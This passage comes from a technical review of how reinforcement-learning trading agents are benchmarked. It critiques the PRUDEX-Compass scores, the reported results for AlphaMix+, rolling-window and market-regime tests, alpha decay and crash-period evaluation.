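A2C, PPO and SAC are general RL algorithms. Four other methods were designed for trading: EIIE, from the 2017 paper by Jiang, Xu and Liang; IMIT, which imitates several types of investor; SARL, which adds predictions of price movements to the state; and DeepTrader, which includes maximum drawdown in its reward. The eighth method is the group's own AlphaMix+.

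Each method was tested on three yearly periods per market with five random seeds, for 60 runs in total. The year before each test period served as validation data. If the researchers followed their stated procedure, the earliest Chinese test had only about three months of prices for training.

### From results to scores

A return of 15% means one thing for cryptocurrencies and another for foreign exchange, so the scores measure everything relative to the market average. If $m$ is the agent's result and $m_{\text{avg}}$ that of the market average, the appendix to the paper defines

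$$S_{\text{profit}} = \left(\frac{m}{m_{\text{avg}}}-0.8\right)\times 250,\qquad S_{\text{risk}} = \left(1.2-\frac{m}{m_{\text{avg}}}\right)\times 250$$

Scores below 0 become 0 and scores above 100 become 100. The profit formula applies to total return and the Sharpe, Calmar and Sortino ratios, and the risk formula applies to volatility and maximum drawdown.

The constants are set so that a result equal to the market average scores 50 and a result 20% better scores 100. A straight line through those two points rises by 50 over a distance of 0.2, so its slope is 250, and it reaches zero at a ratio of 0.8. For risk, the line slopes downward because less is better. Sun and colleagues chose 20% because it worked well in their experiments, and their industry contacts agreed that beating the market by that much is very successful.

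If the market average gains 10% with a drawdown of 20%, and an agent gains 11% with a drawdown of 17%, the agent's return ratio is 1.1 and its profit score is (1.1 − 0.8) × 250 = 75. Its drawdown ratio is 0.85, which gives a risk score of (1.2 − 0.85) × 250 = 87.5. The profit score is capped at 100, which an agent would reach with a gain of 12%, so a gain of 50% would score the same.

When the market average loses money, the profit formula gives agents higher scores for larger losses, because dividing one loss by another gives a positive number. In foreign exchange in 2018, for example, all eight methods lost money, from 4.52% for SARL to 6.15% for EIIE. The results don't include a figure for the market average, but if it lost 5.5%, EIIE would get (1.118 − 0.8) × 250 = 80 points and SARL would get 5. An agent that made a profit would get zero.

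Small positive averages cause trouble too. If the market average gains 0.5%, returns of 0.4% and 0.6% score 0 and 100.

Sun and colleagues seem to have been aware of the sign problem. Their formula for a separate chart of extreme markets multiplies by −1 when the market average is negative, so that the smaller loss again ranks higher. The axis formulas don't include this factor.

Whether the problem distorted the published compass depends on how the group combined the markets, which the appendix describes only as the "average of 4 financial markets". Averaging each market's scores would include the inverted scores from foreign exchange. Averaging the returns before scoring them would mostly avoid this, but cryptocurrencies would then dominate the average. In the latest test period for each market, AlphaMix+ returned 20.7% on US stocks, 14.8% on Chinese stocks, 291% on cryptocurrencies and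 1.2% on foreign exchange, so cryptocurrencies make up 89% of the sum.

### What the other axes contain

**Reliability.** One would expect this score to fall when an agent's results vary a lot between runs. Sun and colleagues plot the share of runs whose total-return score is above each threshold, and use the area under this curve as the reliability score.

That area is the average score. A run that scored 60 counts towards the curve only at thresholds up to 60, so it adds 60 divided by the number of runs to the area. An agent with five runs at 60 therefore has the same area as an agent with three runs at 100 and two at 0, although the second is clearly less reliable. The axis measures profit a second time, and the spread between runs affects it only when extreme results are clipped at 0 or 100.

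**Universality.** The group ranks the methods on the four profit-related metrics. First place earns 100 points and sixth place 0, presumably in steps of 20. The score measures average rank rather than consistency across markets, so a method that comes first half the time and third half the time would score 80, the same as one that always comes second.

The benchmark has eight methods, but seventh and eighth place earn no points under the scale in the appendix. The scale may be left over from an earlier version with six methods. Ranks also depend on which other methods are included, so adding a strong ninth method would lower the universality of the others even if their trading did not change. The calculation does not use the market average, so the mark at 50 has no special meaning here.

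**Diversity.** The group combines two measures. One is based on the entropy of the portfolio weights $w_i$, which is easiest to read in the form

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i\right)$$

The exponential of a portfolio's entropy is 1 if all the money is in one asset and equals the number of assets if the weights are equal. The result tables list the entropy itself. On US stocks in 2021, AlphaMix+ had an entropy of 3.25, about the same as a portfolio spread evenly over 26 of the 29 stocks. SAC's entropy of 1.67 corresponds to about five stocks.

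The other measure, the effective number of bets, accounts for correlation by counting independent sources of risk instead of assets. It ranks the same two methods in the opposite order, with 1.11 for AlphaMix+ and 1.61 for SAC. Large US stocks tend to rise and fall together, so holding nearly all of them is essentially one bet on the market. AlphaMix+ had the highest entropy and the lowest effective number of bets in all three US tests, and a score that combines the two measures hides this difference.

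An equal-weight portfolio scores 100 on entropy and 50 on the number of bets, so the market average isn't at 50 on this axis either. The group also doesn't always favor even portfolios. It says the average holdings of A2C, DeepTrader, PPO and SAC on Chinese stocks were close to uniform, which it calls undesirable because their profits were poor.

**Explainability.** Every method gets 50. Sun and colleagues found too few trading methods designed to explain their decisions, and left the measures for later.

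### AlphaMix+ and its results

Sun and colleagues modelled AlphaMix+ on a trading firm in which several experts make proposals and a senior manager combines them. The experts are SAC agents, each with its own randomly initialised networks. They also learn from different random selections of the same experience, so that they don't all end up with the same policy. During trading, AlphaMix+ averages their proposed actions.

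The third ingredient comes from SUNRISE, an earlier method for general RL. AlphaMix+ gives each piece of experience a weight in training:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{Ts}} + k$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the experts' estimates of future reward, and the group set $T$ to 20 and $k$ to 0.5. The weight is 1 when the experts agree completely, falls to 0.62 at a standard deviation of 0.1, and never goes below 0.5. The group calls this "risk-aware", but the risk it addresses is learning from a bad estimate, and the formula does not penalise volatility or drawdown.

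These are the returns of AlphaMix+, averaged over five seeds, and its rank among the eight methods:

| Market | Latest test | Middle test | Earliest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks (2021, 2020, 2019) | 20.7%, 1st | 12.7%, 3rd | 25.1%, 4th |
| Chinese stocks (2020, 2019, 2018) | 14.8%, 2nd | 32.2%, 3rd | −0.7%, 2nd |
| Cryptocurrencies (2021, 2020, 2019) | 291%, 3rd | 33.8%, 5th | 68.3%, 5th |
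| Foreign exchange (2019, 2018, 2017) | 1.2%, 2nd | −4.9%, 2nd | 7.2%, 2nd |

AlphaMix+ earned the highest return in only one of 12 tests but ranked in the top three in nine. It had the highest Sharpe ratio in four. This is a respectable record that a ranking by best single result would not show.

The paper makes several bigger claims about AlphaMix+. Sun and colleagues write in the abstract that it beats the market average on all six axes, which is impossible for explainability because every method scores 50 there. In the compass caption, they give it the highest score on four of the six axes, and in the main text they put it ahead on all five that they scored.

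It is unclear how much of this record came from learning, because in three of the four markets AlphaMix+ held something close to an equal-weight portfolio. The entropy of its portfolio matches an equal split across 25 or 26 of the 29 US stocks, eight or nine of the nine cryptocurrencies and about 20 of the 22 currencies. It was more selective on Chinese stocks, with about 23 out of 47. Averaging the proposals of several agents evens out the weights. An equal-weight portfolio would be expected to rank roughly this steadily near the top among more concentrated rivals, so the most important comparison is with the market average. The detailed results have no row for the market average, which is used only in calculating the scores and can't be recovered from them.

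### The ablation and a problem with the drawdowns

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out which ones matter. Sun and colleagues compared SAC, a plain ensemble of SAC agents, the ensemble with either of the two extras (the weighting and the random selections of experience), and the full method. They did this for one test year in each market. Each cell gives return and maximum drawdown:

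| Test | SAC | Plain ensemble | Full AlphaMix+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks, 2020 | 7.8%, 42.8% | 10.2%, 31.6% | 12.7%, 38.2% |
| Chinese stocks, 2020 | 13.4%, 29.9% | 13.6%, 19.0% | 14.8%, 29.1% |
| Cryptocurrencies, 2020 | 16.0%, 55.7% | 24.4%, 44.8% | 33.8%, 46.5% |
| Foreign exchange, 2019 | −1.0%, 6.9% | 1.1%, 4.2% | 1.2%, 3.8% |

Most of the improvement in drawdown comes simply from using an ensemble. Together, the two extras raised return by 2.5 percentage points and drawdown by 6.6 points on US stocks, and by 1.2 and 10.1 points on Chinese stocks. Whether they helped depends on the ratio used, because the Sharpe ratio rose in both markets while the Calmar ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.47 on US stocks and from 0.77 to 0.53 on Chinese stocks.

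The reported figures show that AlphaMix+ made more profit but had deeper losses, though the drawdowns look odd. Adding either component alone left the drawdown almost unchanged, at about 32% on US stocks and 19% on Chinese stocks, but adding both increased it sharply. Volatility barely changed, at 2.15% a day for the plain US ensemble and 2.16% for the full method. The rows for SAC and the full method also match the main results exactly, which suggests that they were calculated in a different batch from the rows in between.

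The main results have a strange pattern of their own in rising markets. These are the US figures for 2019, without IMIT, whose numbers have a separate problem:

| Method | Return | Reported maximum drawdown | Rise over the year, as a share of the final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 20.5% | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| PPO | 21.5% | 19.4% | 17.7% |
| DeepTrader | 22.9% | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| AlphaMix+ | 25.1% | 22.3% | 20.1% |
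| SAC | 27.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| SARL | 27.7% | 24.7% | 21.7% |
| EIIE | 30.2% | 25.2% | 23.2% |

Methods that earned more always had deeper reported drawdowns. The drawdowns are also far too large for such a calm year. For AlphaMix+'s return and daily volatility of 0.73%, the Brownian-motion formula gives an expected drawdown of about 7.5%. The formula is only rough over a single year, but the reported drawdown was 22.3%, about three times as large.

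The numbers would make sense if the program had measured the gap between the account's lowest and highest values without checking which came first. In a rising year, that gap is mostly the profit. The paper's definition has the right order, so any mistake would be in the calculation.

It could also explain the jump in the ablation. Suppose a portfolio rises from 100 to 102, crashes to 69.6 and recovers to 112.7 by the end of the year. Its true drawdown is 32%, but its lowest value is 38% below its highest. If the group calculated drawdown differently for the full method and the plain ensemble, AlphaMix+ may not carry extra risk. Daily account values would settle the question, but until someone checks them, the benchmark's drawdowns for rising years are poor evidence about any method, including DeepTrader's apparently deep drawdown on US stocks in 2021.

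### Baselines, tuning, costs and repeated rows

Apart from the market average, every method in the comparison uses RL. Sun and colleagues say this is because RL methods generally outperform others in trading and because the benchmark is about RL. The second reason is fair, but for the first they cite three papers on other approaches, including a study of momentum trading and the machine-learning program LightGBM, which can't show that RL beats those approaches. A simple forecasting model or a momentum rule would have been a useful addition, especially as Lin and colleagues later found that most of their RL agents did worse than buy-and-hold.

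The group didn't tune all the methods equally. It searched over many settings for AlphaMix+ on cryptocurrencies and foreign exchange, including 100 combinations of values for three parameters, and reused the results for stocks. For five of the other methods, it took existing settings from the original authors or from FinRL, an open-source library for RL trading. The group points out that those settings had already been tuned for finance, but they hadn't been tuned for these datasets.

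It is also unclear whether the reported returns are net of trading costs. The paper includes no such costs in its equation for the portfolio's value or its worked example of a reward, but the environment is based on one from FinRL, so the code may still deduct a fee. At a fee of 0.1%, trading as heavily as TD3 did in Abbade and Costa's flat-fee experiment would cost about 4.8% of the account per year, nearly as much as the 4.9 points by which AlphaMix+ beat SAC on US stocks in 2020. Such a cost could also change the scores substantially, because if the market average gains 15%, the whole scale from 0 to 100 covers only returns between 12% and 18%.

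IMIT's printed results for Chinese stocks are the same in 2018 and 2019 on almost every metric, with a loss of 7.14% in both years, although every other method gained at least 22% in 2019. Its foreign-exchange results for 2018 and 2019 also repeat. On cryptocurrencies, its return for 2019 is exactly double that for 2020, with an identical drawdown. On US stocks, it gained 20.6% in 2019 and lost 20.6% in 2020. Copying errors seem the most likely explanation. They don't directly affect the results of AlphaMix+, but they do affect ranks, and therefore universality. Without IMIT, AlphaMix+ would have had the highest return in two tests instead of one.

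The discussion of volatility also contradicts the result tables. According to the text, SAC did best on this measure and AlphaMix+ was more volatile. In the tables, SAC is more volatile than AlphaMix+ in all 12 tests, so the ranking in the text may be reversed.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the benchmark. They plan to add measures of explainability and alpha decay, non-RL methods, better procedures for normalising and summarising results, a tool that sorts periods into rising and falling markets, and a simulator that generates unseen data. They also write that covering every element of the compass is "not a panacea".

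### Later platforms and environments

Later in 2023, the same group released a much larger platform. In *TradeMaster*, Sun, Qin and colleagues describe 13 datasets and environments for six kinds of trading task, with options for trading costs and slippage (the difference between the expected price and the one a trader gets). They kept five of the compass's six axes and dropped explainability. They describe the compass as an independent tool outside the platform's main pipeline.

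The platform's demonstration covers eight methods on 29 stocks from the Dow Jones index. This time the group searched for good settings for the rival methods too, and AlphaMix+ was not among them. Six of the eight:

| Method | Total return | Maximum drawdown | Daily volatility | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 57.2% | 32.4% | 1.37% | 2.61 |
| DDPG | 57.0% | 32.4% | 1.37% | 2.67 |
| SARL | 52.1% | 32.2% | 1.42% | 2.76 |
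| PPO | 51.0% | 32.5% | 1.37% | 2.14 |
| EIIE | 49.7% | 30.9% | 1.36% | 3.37 |
| IMIT | −5.0% | 50.5% | 2.08% | 1.46 |

Well-tuned general algorithms earned the most, and no method was best at everything. Sun and colleagues also say that the methods designed for trading controlled risk better because of their risk-related components, but the table hardly supports this. SARL's drawdown is about the same as the general algorithms' and its volatility is higher, while IMIT is the worst on both measures.

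EIIE had the best risk control, and its entropy was 3.368, about the highest possible for 29 stocks (ln 29 = 3.367). It therefore held the equal-weight portfolio, or one indistinguishable from it, which provides the baseline that the table otherwise lacks. Six of the other seven methods earned between one and eight percentage points more than EIIE, with slightly deeper drawdowns, which is mildly encouraging for RL.

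FinRL Contests, which runs public competitions for trading agents, found that many open-source market environments were outdated and inconsistent, which made results hard to reproduce. If two papers use different environments, a difference in profit may come from the environment and not from the agent. The contests' *Environments for Stock Trading Task* therefore changes only the environment and keeps the data, agent, training procedure, seeds and metrics the same. The agent trades a single stock, Apple, at a cost of 0.1% for each purchase or sale. A test on one stock can't measure diversity or universality, but this one isolates the effect of the environment, which PRUDEX-Compass is not designed to do.

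*Standard Market Environments for Financial Reinforcement Learning* also fills the gap in the baselines. It compares agents with the equal-weight portfolio, market indices and a mean-variance portfolio, a standard finance method that balances expected return against variance. When Abbade and Costa surveyed open-source environments in 2026, most still assumed fixed or negligible trading costs. Their own three environments log every trade so that researchers can see what an agent paid.

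### Weights and scales in a composite score

Showing all six scores on one chart lets a reader quickly see when a profitable method has a poor risk score, and an empty slot on the outer ring shows which test a paper skipped. Sun and colleagues leave the weighting to the reader instead of adding the scores together. They suggest that cautious traders look mainly at risk and that international firms look at universality and diversity.

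Within an axis, however, somebody has to combine several metrics, and the appendix doesn't give the weights for profit and risk. The scale matters as much as the weights. TD3 and EIIE from the TradeMaster results make a convenient example, with EIIE standing in for the market average. Assume that the risk score is the mean of the scores for drawdown and volatility, and that an investor gives 30% of the weight to total return and 70% to risk:

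| | TD3 | EIIE |
|---|---|---|
| **100 points for beating the average by 20%** | | |
| Profit score | 88 | 50 |
| Risk score | 43 | 50 |
| Weighted total | 56 | 50 |
| **100 points for beating the average by 5%** | | |
| Profit score | 100 | 50 |
| Risk score | 20 | 50 |
| Weighted total | 44 | 50 |

The agents, the results and the investor's weights are the same in both halves, but the winner changes. On the narrower scale, TD3's profit score reaches the maximum of 100, while TD3 loses four times as many points as before for its slightly higher risk. The constant therefore decides the ranking in this example, although Sun and colleagues write that constants such as the 20% only make the plot easier to read and don't affect the robustness of the axes.

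The chart's shape also distorts comparisons, because people tend to judge a hexagon by its area. A method that scores 100 on three neighbouring axes and 0 on the rest fills a third of the hexagon, but the same three scores on alternating axes produce an area of zero. The order of the axes is arbitrary, so it is better to compare methods using the numbers. Sun and colleagues printed these for eight metrics in all 12 tests, and people outside the group needed them to spot the repeated rows and strange drawdowns.

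## Tests over successive time windows and market regimes

Sun and colleagues tested each method on three different years per market, since a single period may simply happen to suit one agent. The usual way of organising such tests is the rolling-window or walk-forward test, which repeats the whole cycle of training and testing while moving through history:

1. Train the agent on a stretch of past prices.
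2. Use the next stretch, the validation period, to choose settings or a saved version of the agent.
3. Run the chosen agent once on the stretch after that and record the results.
4. Move all three periods forward, usually by the length of the test period, and train a new agent.

Go, Deb and Banerjee (2026), in *Plan Before You Trade*, used this schedule:

| Window | Training | Validation | Test |
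|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014–2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| 2 | 2015–2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| 3 | 2016–2023 | 2024 | 2025 |

The year 2023 is test data in the first row, validation data in the second and training data in the third. This reuse is legitimate because an investor who retrained an agent at the start of 2025 would have known the prices of 2023.

Any schedule of this kind is defined by the training length $W$, the test length $H$ and the step $\Delta$ between windows, all in days. In the notation of *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), window $k$ trains on days $(k-1)\Delta+1$ to $(k-1)\Delta+W$ and tests on the next $H$ days. With $W=252$ and $H=\Delta=63$, this gives 34 quarterly tests in a ten-year sample. If $\Delta$ is shorter than $H$, the test periods overlap.

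### Retrained and frozen agents

The schedule above has a fixed training length, so each new window drops the oldest year. An expanding schedule keeps the earlier years and adds new ones. A training window of 2016–2023 excludes the 2008 financial crisis. An expanding schedule that starts in 2000 includes it, but also includes many years of markets that may no longer resemble the present. Expanding schedules also give later agents more data, which makes their results harder to compare with those of earlier agents.

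When a method is retrained for each window, every window tests a different policy, so the average result measures the training procedure rather than any single policy. To find out how long one policy stays useful, researchers have to run it unchanged through several successive windows.

Retraining an agent for each test window takes a lot of computing. In *AlphaZeroBeta*, Belyakov (2026) trained a PPO agent from scratch for each of 22 half-year tests between 2014 and 2024, using 36 months of data for training and six for validation. Doing this for seven stock indices and nine seeds took about 12 days on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs. The agent balances bets on rising and falling stocks to cancel out market movements. Its Sharpe ratio averaged 1.25 across the seven markets, against 0.70 for the best baseline in each.

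Belyakov reports Sharpe ratios over 22 half-year windows, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.48 across windows and seeds. That spread is too small to be believable. A Sharpe ratio from half a year of daily returns has a standard error of about 1.4 on the annual scale, so the windows should differ by roughly that much even if the agent's skill never changed. Perhaps the reported figures describe some other spread, such as that between seeds over the full period. The drawdowns look wrong too. The paper gives 67% for holding the S&P 500, which never fell more than about 34% from a peak in those years.

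### Three test years for FinPILOT

Go and colleagues tested FinPILOT, a method that keeps adjusting an agent after training, against the same agent without these adjustments. Every day, a separate model forecasts prices for the next 50 days. FinPILOT creates 512 variations on that forecast, computes what the agent would earn on each, and changes the agent's policy slightly to raise average earnings while penalising bad outcomes. The agent then makes one day's trade.

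The experiment covered five algorithms, three test years and five seeds, on 28 stocks from the Dow Jones index and on 22 currency pairs. These are the stock results, averaged over the three years and after a 0.1% trading fee:

| | Return, frozen | Return, FinPILOT | Maximum drawdown, frozen | Maximum drawdown, FinPILOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 13.4% | 23.6% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| SAC | 13.8% | 16.0% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
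| A2C | 13.7% | 27.2% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| TD3 | 12.9% | 36.3% | 11.5% | 14.2% |
| DDPG | 10.8% | 36.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |

FinPILOT earned a higher return than the frozen agent in all 15 combinations of algorithm and year. It also increased the maximum drawdown in 12 of them, which returns alone would not show. For A2C in 2024, the return rose from 10.9% to 12.3%, but the maximum drawdown rose from 6.2% to 9.1%, and both the Sharpe and Calmar ratios fell. An investor could reasonably prefer the frozen agent in that case. The Sharpe ratio improved in 13 of the 15 combinations, so the extra return usually made up for the extra volatility.

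On currencies, FinPILOT reduced the average drawdown for all five algorithms and raised the return in 13 of 15 cases. Testing only stocks or only currencies would have led to the wrong general conclusion about drawdown.

The frozen agents were a weak starting point, since buy-and-hold returned 14.7% on the stocks, more than any of them. Based on the paper's figures for the equal-weight portfolio, an equal split between cash and the 28 stocks would have returned about 13.8% with a 9.8% drawdown, exactly matching SAC's results. The same calculation matches SAC on currencies. SAC's frozen policy was probably close to an equal split, so FinPILOT had little learned trading skill to improve.

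Averaging yearly drawdowns also makes the risk look smaller. TD3 with FinPILOT had an average yearly drawdown of 14.2%, but its drawdown in 2025 was 18.4%, so somebody invested for all three years would have had a drawdown of at least 18.4%. The peak is also reset at the start of each year, so a fall that lasts from November to February is counted as two smaller ones.

### DDPG's lead disappears after retraining

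Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, compared agents trained once with agents retrained during the test. The agents traded shares in 20 large US companies, with 2000–2018 as the initial training period and 2019–2020 as the test period. They split the test period into slices and retrained the second group before each one on all the data up to that point (an expanding window).

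| | Annual return, once → retrained | Sharpe ratio, once → retrained | Maximum drawdown, once → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 20.5% → 29.8% | 0.82 → 0.99 | 31.1% → 33.5% |
| PPO | 27.9% → 32.2% | 1.09 → 1.30 | 25.3% → 22.8% |
| DDPG | 55.5% → 29.8% | 1.38 → 1.09 | 33.5% → 33.5% |
| TD3 | 42.0% → 41.9% | 1.37 → 1.27 | 25.2% → 28.7% |
| SAC | 39.0% → 40.4% | 1.33 → 1.28 | 24.2% → 23.2% |

DDPG had the highest return and Sharpe ratio when trained once. After retraining, it had narrowly the lowest return and the second-lowest Sharpe ratio, while TD3 had the highest return and PPO the highest Sharpe ratio. Wang and Zhang suspect that the settings they had tuned for DDPG suited the single training run but not every later one. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so DDPG's 55.5% return when trained once may have been luck.

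I would not conclude much from DDPG's unchanged drawdown. The same 33.52% appears in three of the ten rows, although those portfolios had betas of 1.02, 1.14 and 1.24 and should have fallen by different amounts in the same crash.

Retraining did not add new market conditions either, because all the slices fall within the same two years, when the market rose strongly apart from the COVID crash. The 20 companies were also among the largest survivors of the previous two decades, and the results include no figure for buying and holding them.

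### How researchers label market regimes

A single calendar year can contain very different market conditions, as 2020 did with its crash and rally. Many researchers therefore group days by market behaviour instead of by year, using one of three methods.

*EvoNash-MARL* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds to classify market periods. A period is a bull market if the average recent return is above one limit, a bear market if it is below another, and a shock if volatility exceeds a set multiple of its usual level. All other periods are sideways. These rules are easy to check, but a crash can qualify as both a bear market and a shock, so the rules need an order of priority.

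Clustering algorithms such as k-means group days with similar features. *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) forms three groups using features such as volatility and recent drawdown, then compares the groups with known crises, including those of 1973–74 and 2008. The researcher has to choose the number of groups.

**Hidden Markov models** assume that the market is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state has its own distribution of returns, and a table gives the probability of moving from one state to another by the next day. *Conformal bandits* (2025) describes such a model with bull, neutral and bear states. Researchers have to name the states themselves. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) gave the name "crisis" to the state with the highest average VIX, an index of expected volatility.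 In their training data, stocks had an annual volatility of 9% in the bull state, 18% in the bear state and 44% in the crisis state.

A small example shows why labels made with hindsight differ from what an agent could have known. Suppose there are two states, calm and crisis, with daily volatilities of 0.6% and 2.8% and normally distributed returns that average zero. The chance of moving from calm to crisis overnight is 1%, and the chance of moving back is 5%. After a long calm, the market falls 2% on Monday. With $p$ as the prior probability of a crisis and $L$ as the likelihood of such a fall in each state, the updated probability is

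$$P(\text{crisis}) = \frac{p\,L_{\text{crisis}}}{p\,L_{\text{crisis}}+(1-p)\,L_{\text{calm}}}$$

A 2% fall is about 43 times as likely in a crisis as in a calm market, but $p$ was only 1%, so the probability of a crisis rises to only 30% and Monday's label remains "calm". On Tuesday the market falls another 1.5%, the probability reaches 64%, and the label changes to "crisis".

Once the data include Tuesday's fall, the model estimates a 63% probability that the crisis had already begun on Monday. A researcher who labels the whole history afterwards will therefore mark Monday as a crisis day, and an agent that receives this label has information from the future. Labels that use only data up to each day are called filtered, and those that use the whole series are called smoothed.

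Hindsight can also enter through the model's settings. If researchers estimate volatilities or group boundaries from the full history, even a filtered label depends on later data. Yıldız and colleagues avoided both problems by fitting the model on data up to 2020 and using filtered labels in the test. *Regime-Based Portfolio Allocation Using Hidden Markov Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise fits its model on the first 70% of the data.

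Regime labels that use only the data available at the time lag behind market changes. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) points out that a slow classifier leaves the wrong policy in place after the market changes, while a fast one causes needless switching.

Smoothed labels are fine for describing results after the test, as long as the agent has no access to them. Even then, they partly sort days by their outcome. If "bear" means the months in which the market fell, any agent that held a lot of cash will look skilful in bear markets.

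### A good Sharpe ratio from one regime

Here is an invented agent's record over 60 months, split by regime:

| Regime | Months | Agent's average month | Agent's monthly volatility | Agent's annualised Sharpe ratio | Equal weight's average month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm rise | 42 | +2.2% | 2.5% | 3.05 | +2.0% |
| Sideways | 12 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.00 | +0.2% |
| Volatile fall | 6 | −3.0% | 6.0% | −1.73 | −2.5% |
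| All months | 60 | +1.24% | 3.5% | 1.21 | +1.19% |

The agent has a respectable overall Sharpe ratio of 1.21 and slightly beats the equal-weight portfolio, but all of its profit and advantage come from the period when the market rose calmly.

The overall figures depend on the share of months $p_k$ that each regime takes up:

$$\bar r=\sum_k p_k\bar r_k,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_k p_k\left[\sigma_k^2+(\bar r_k-\bar r)^2\right]$$

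The next five years might contain 24 calm months, 18 sideways months and 18 months of volatile falls. If the agent performs exactly as before in each regime, the change in the mix of regimes alone lowers its average return to −0.02% a month and its Sharpe ratio to about zero. The equal-weight portfolio still gains 0.11% a month.

A table of results by market regime should include the number of days or months in each regime, a baseline and a measure of risk. *RegimeFolio* (2025), which tests a forecasting system rather than an RL agent, compares its returns with those of the S&P 500 in three volatility regimes and reports a Sharpe ratio for each.

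Results from Yıldız and colleagues show how an average over all test days can hide failures in one regime. They trained PPO agents to follow investment rules that depend on the regime, such as holding at most 80% in stocks in a bull market and 30% in a crisis. The equal-weight portfolio broke the rules on all 97 crisis days and no others, which amounted to 7.2% of test days. Their best agent broke them on 4.8% of days overall and 25% of crisis days. An ordinary PPO agent that received the regime label but no training on the rules raised its share of stocks from 55% in bull markets to 68% in crises.

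*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests trading agents built on language models over two decades, with RL agents among the baselines. It finds the language-model agents too cautious in bull markets and too aggressive in bear markets. On 91 randomly selected stocks, four RL algorithms earned between 1.4% and 3.7% a year, compared with 6.7% for buy-and-hold. Their average drawdowns were smaller, at 9% to 18% compared with 35% for buy-and-hold, but their Sharpe ratios were lower.

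Market regimes also affect validation. In *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), the validation period for Bitcoin agents was a bull market and the test period a bear market. The agent with the best validation Sharpe ratio, 2.11, lost 23% in the test and came third. A DDPG agent with a lower validation score was the only one to make money. On Tesla shares, the two agents with the best validation scores also did best in the test.

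### How many observations a rolling test contains

FinPILOT's 15 improvements out of 15 are weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be, because all five algorithms traded the same stocks in the same three years with the same forecasting model. A year in which the forecasts worked would help all five. If each improvement were an independent coin toss, the probability of getting all 15 would be 1 in 32,768. If only the years count as independent, the probability of three successes is 1 in 8. Go and colleagues themselves call for tests in more market regimes.

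Overlapping windows add little independent evidence. *AlphaQuanter* (2025), which uses RL to train a language-model agent, reports averages over three-month windows that move forward seven days at a time between January and June 2025. This gives about 13 windows, but neighbouring windows share about 92% of their days, and the period is only long enough for two that don't overlap. The market shock over US tariffs in early April falls in every window except the first, so the average counts one event about a dozen times.

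Making more trades doesn't test an agent in more market regimes. An agent that trades every minute through a calm year makes thousands of trades, but they don't show how it would perform in a crash. Even the 97 crisis days in the test by Yıldız and colleagues provide fewer than 97 independent observations. The paper counts 18 days within three days of a switch to crisis, which suggests only about six separate episodes.

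Short tests in one market regime can produce very high Sharpe ratios. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a language-model system with ratios of 5.60 to 8.21, all from three months of a rising market. It recommends that researchers report results from several non-overlapping windows and how much those results vary.

Jia and colleagues build that variation into their score. If $s_w$ is the Sharpe ratio of the agent's return above the benchmark in window $w$, then

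$$\text{score}=\bar s-\lambda_1\,\text{Std}(s_w)-\lambda_2\,\bigl|\min(0,\min_w s_w)\bigr|$$

For example, one agent might have ratios of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 over four windows, and another 2.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4. The second has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.60, but with both penalties set to 0.5, its score is −0.13 against 0.56. Like maximum drawdown, the score depends on the length of the test, because the worst window's result can only fall or stay the same as windows are added.

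One paper's system earned 19.6% a year from 2014 to early 2024, compared with 11.7% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The evaluation protocol used 120 time windows, but the system did not pass the statistical tests that account for having tried many strategies.

### Alpha decay

Comparing results across successive windows can also reveal alpha decay, the fading of a strategy's edge. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) attributes this decay both to changing markets and to other traders exploiting the same signal.

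Most direct measurements concern forecasting signals rather than RL agents. Researchers often evaluate these signals by their information coefficient, the correlation between a signal and later returns. In *AlphaAgent* (2025), the coefficients of several well-known signals for Chinese stocks fell from 0.022–0.036 to almost zero over five years. An RL agent may not produce a forecast, so the natural equivalent is its return above a baseline in each window.

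Comparing frozen with retrained models helps to separate at least two possible causes of a decline in performance. If only the frozen model gets worse, it is out of date and needs retraining. *QuantBench* (2025) found this pattern for forecasting models on US stocks from 2021 to 2023: retraining every three months worked best, and never retraining worked worst. If the retrained model also gets worse, the trading opportunity may be disappearing. In *Trading with the Devil* (2025), the Sharpe ratio of a strategy based on a forecasting model fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, even though the researchers retuned the model every week. A shift to a less favourable regime could produce the same trend.

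Averaged over the five algorithms, FinPILOT added 28.8 percentage points to the return on stocks in 2023, 8.2 in 2024 and 7.8 in 2025, but three years are far too few to establish a trend. A Sharpe ratio from one year of daily returns has a standard error of about 1, so the slope of a straight line through three yearly ratios has a standard error of about 0.7 per year. If an agent's true Sharpe ratio fell from 1.5 to 0.5 over those years, the slope would be −0.5 per year, which is smaller than the standard error. With ten yearly windows, the standard error drops to 0.11, and a decline of that speed would be easy to detect.

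## Tests on past market crashes

A rolling test includes a crash only if one falls within the test years. A crash test looks at the crisis on its own. The researcher trains an agent on earlier data, runs it through a past crisis and compares its loss with that of a baseline such as the equal-weight portfolio. Gort and colleagues, for example, used the cryptocurrency crash of 2022. (Some researchers invent crashes instead.)

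### Choosing the window, the training data and the measure

The dates can decide the result. This is the S&P 500 in 2020, based on closing prices without dividends:

| Window | Total return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February to 23 March (peak to low) | −33.9% | 33.9% |
| 19 February to 30 April | −14.0% | 33.9% |
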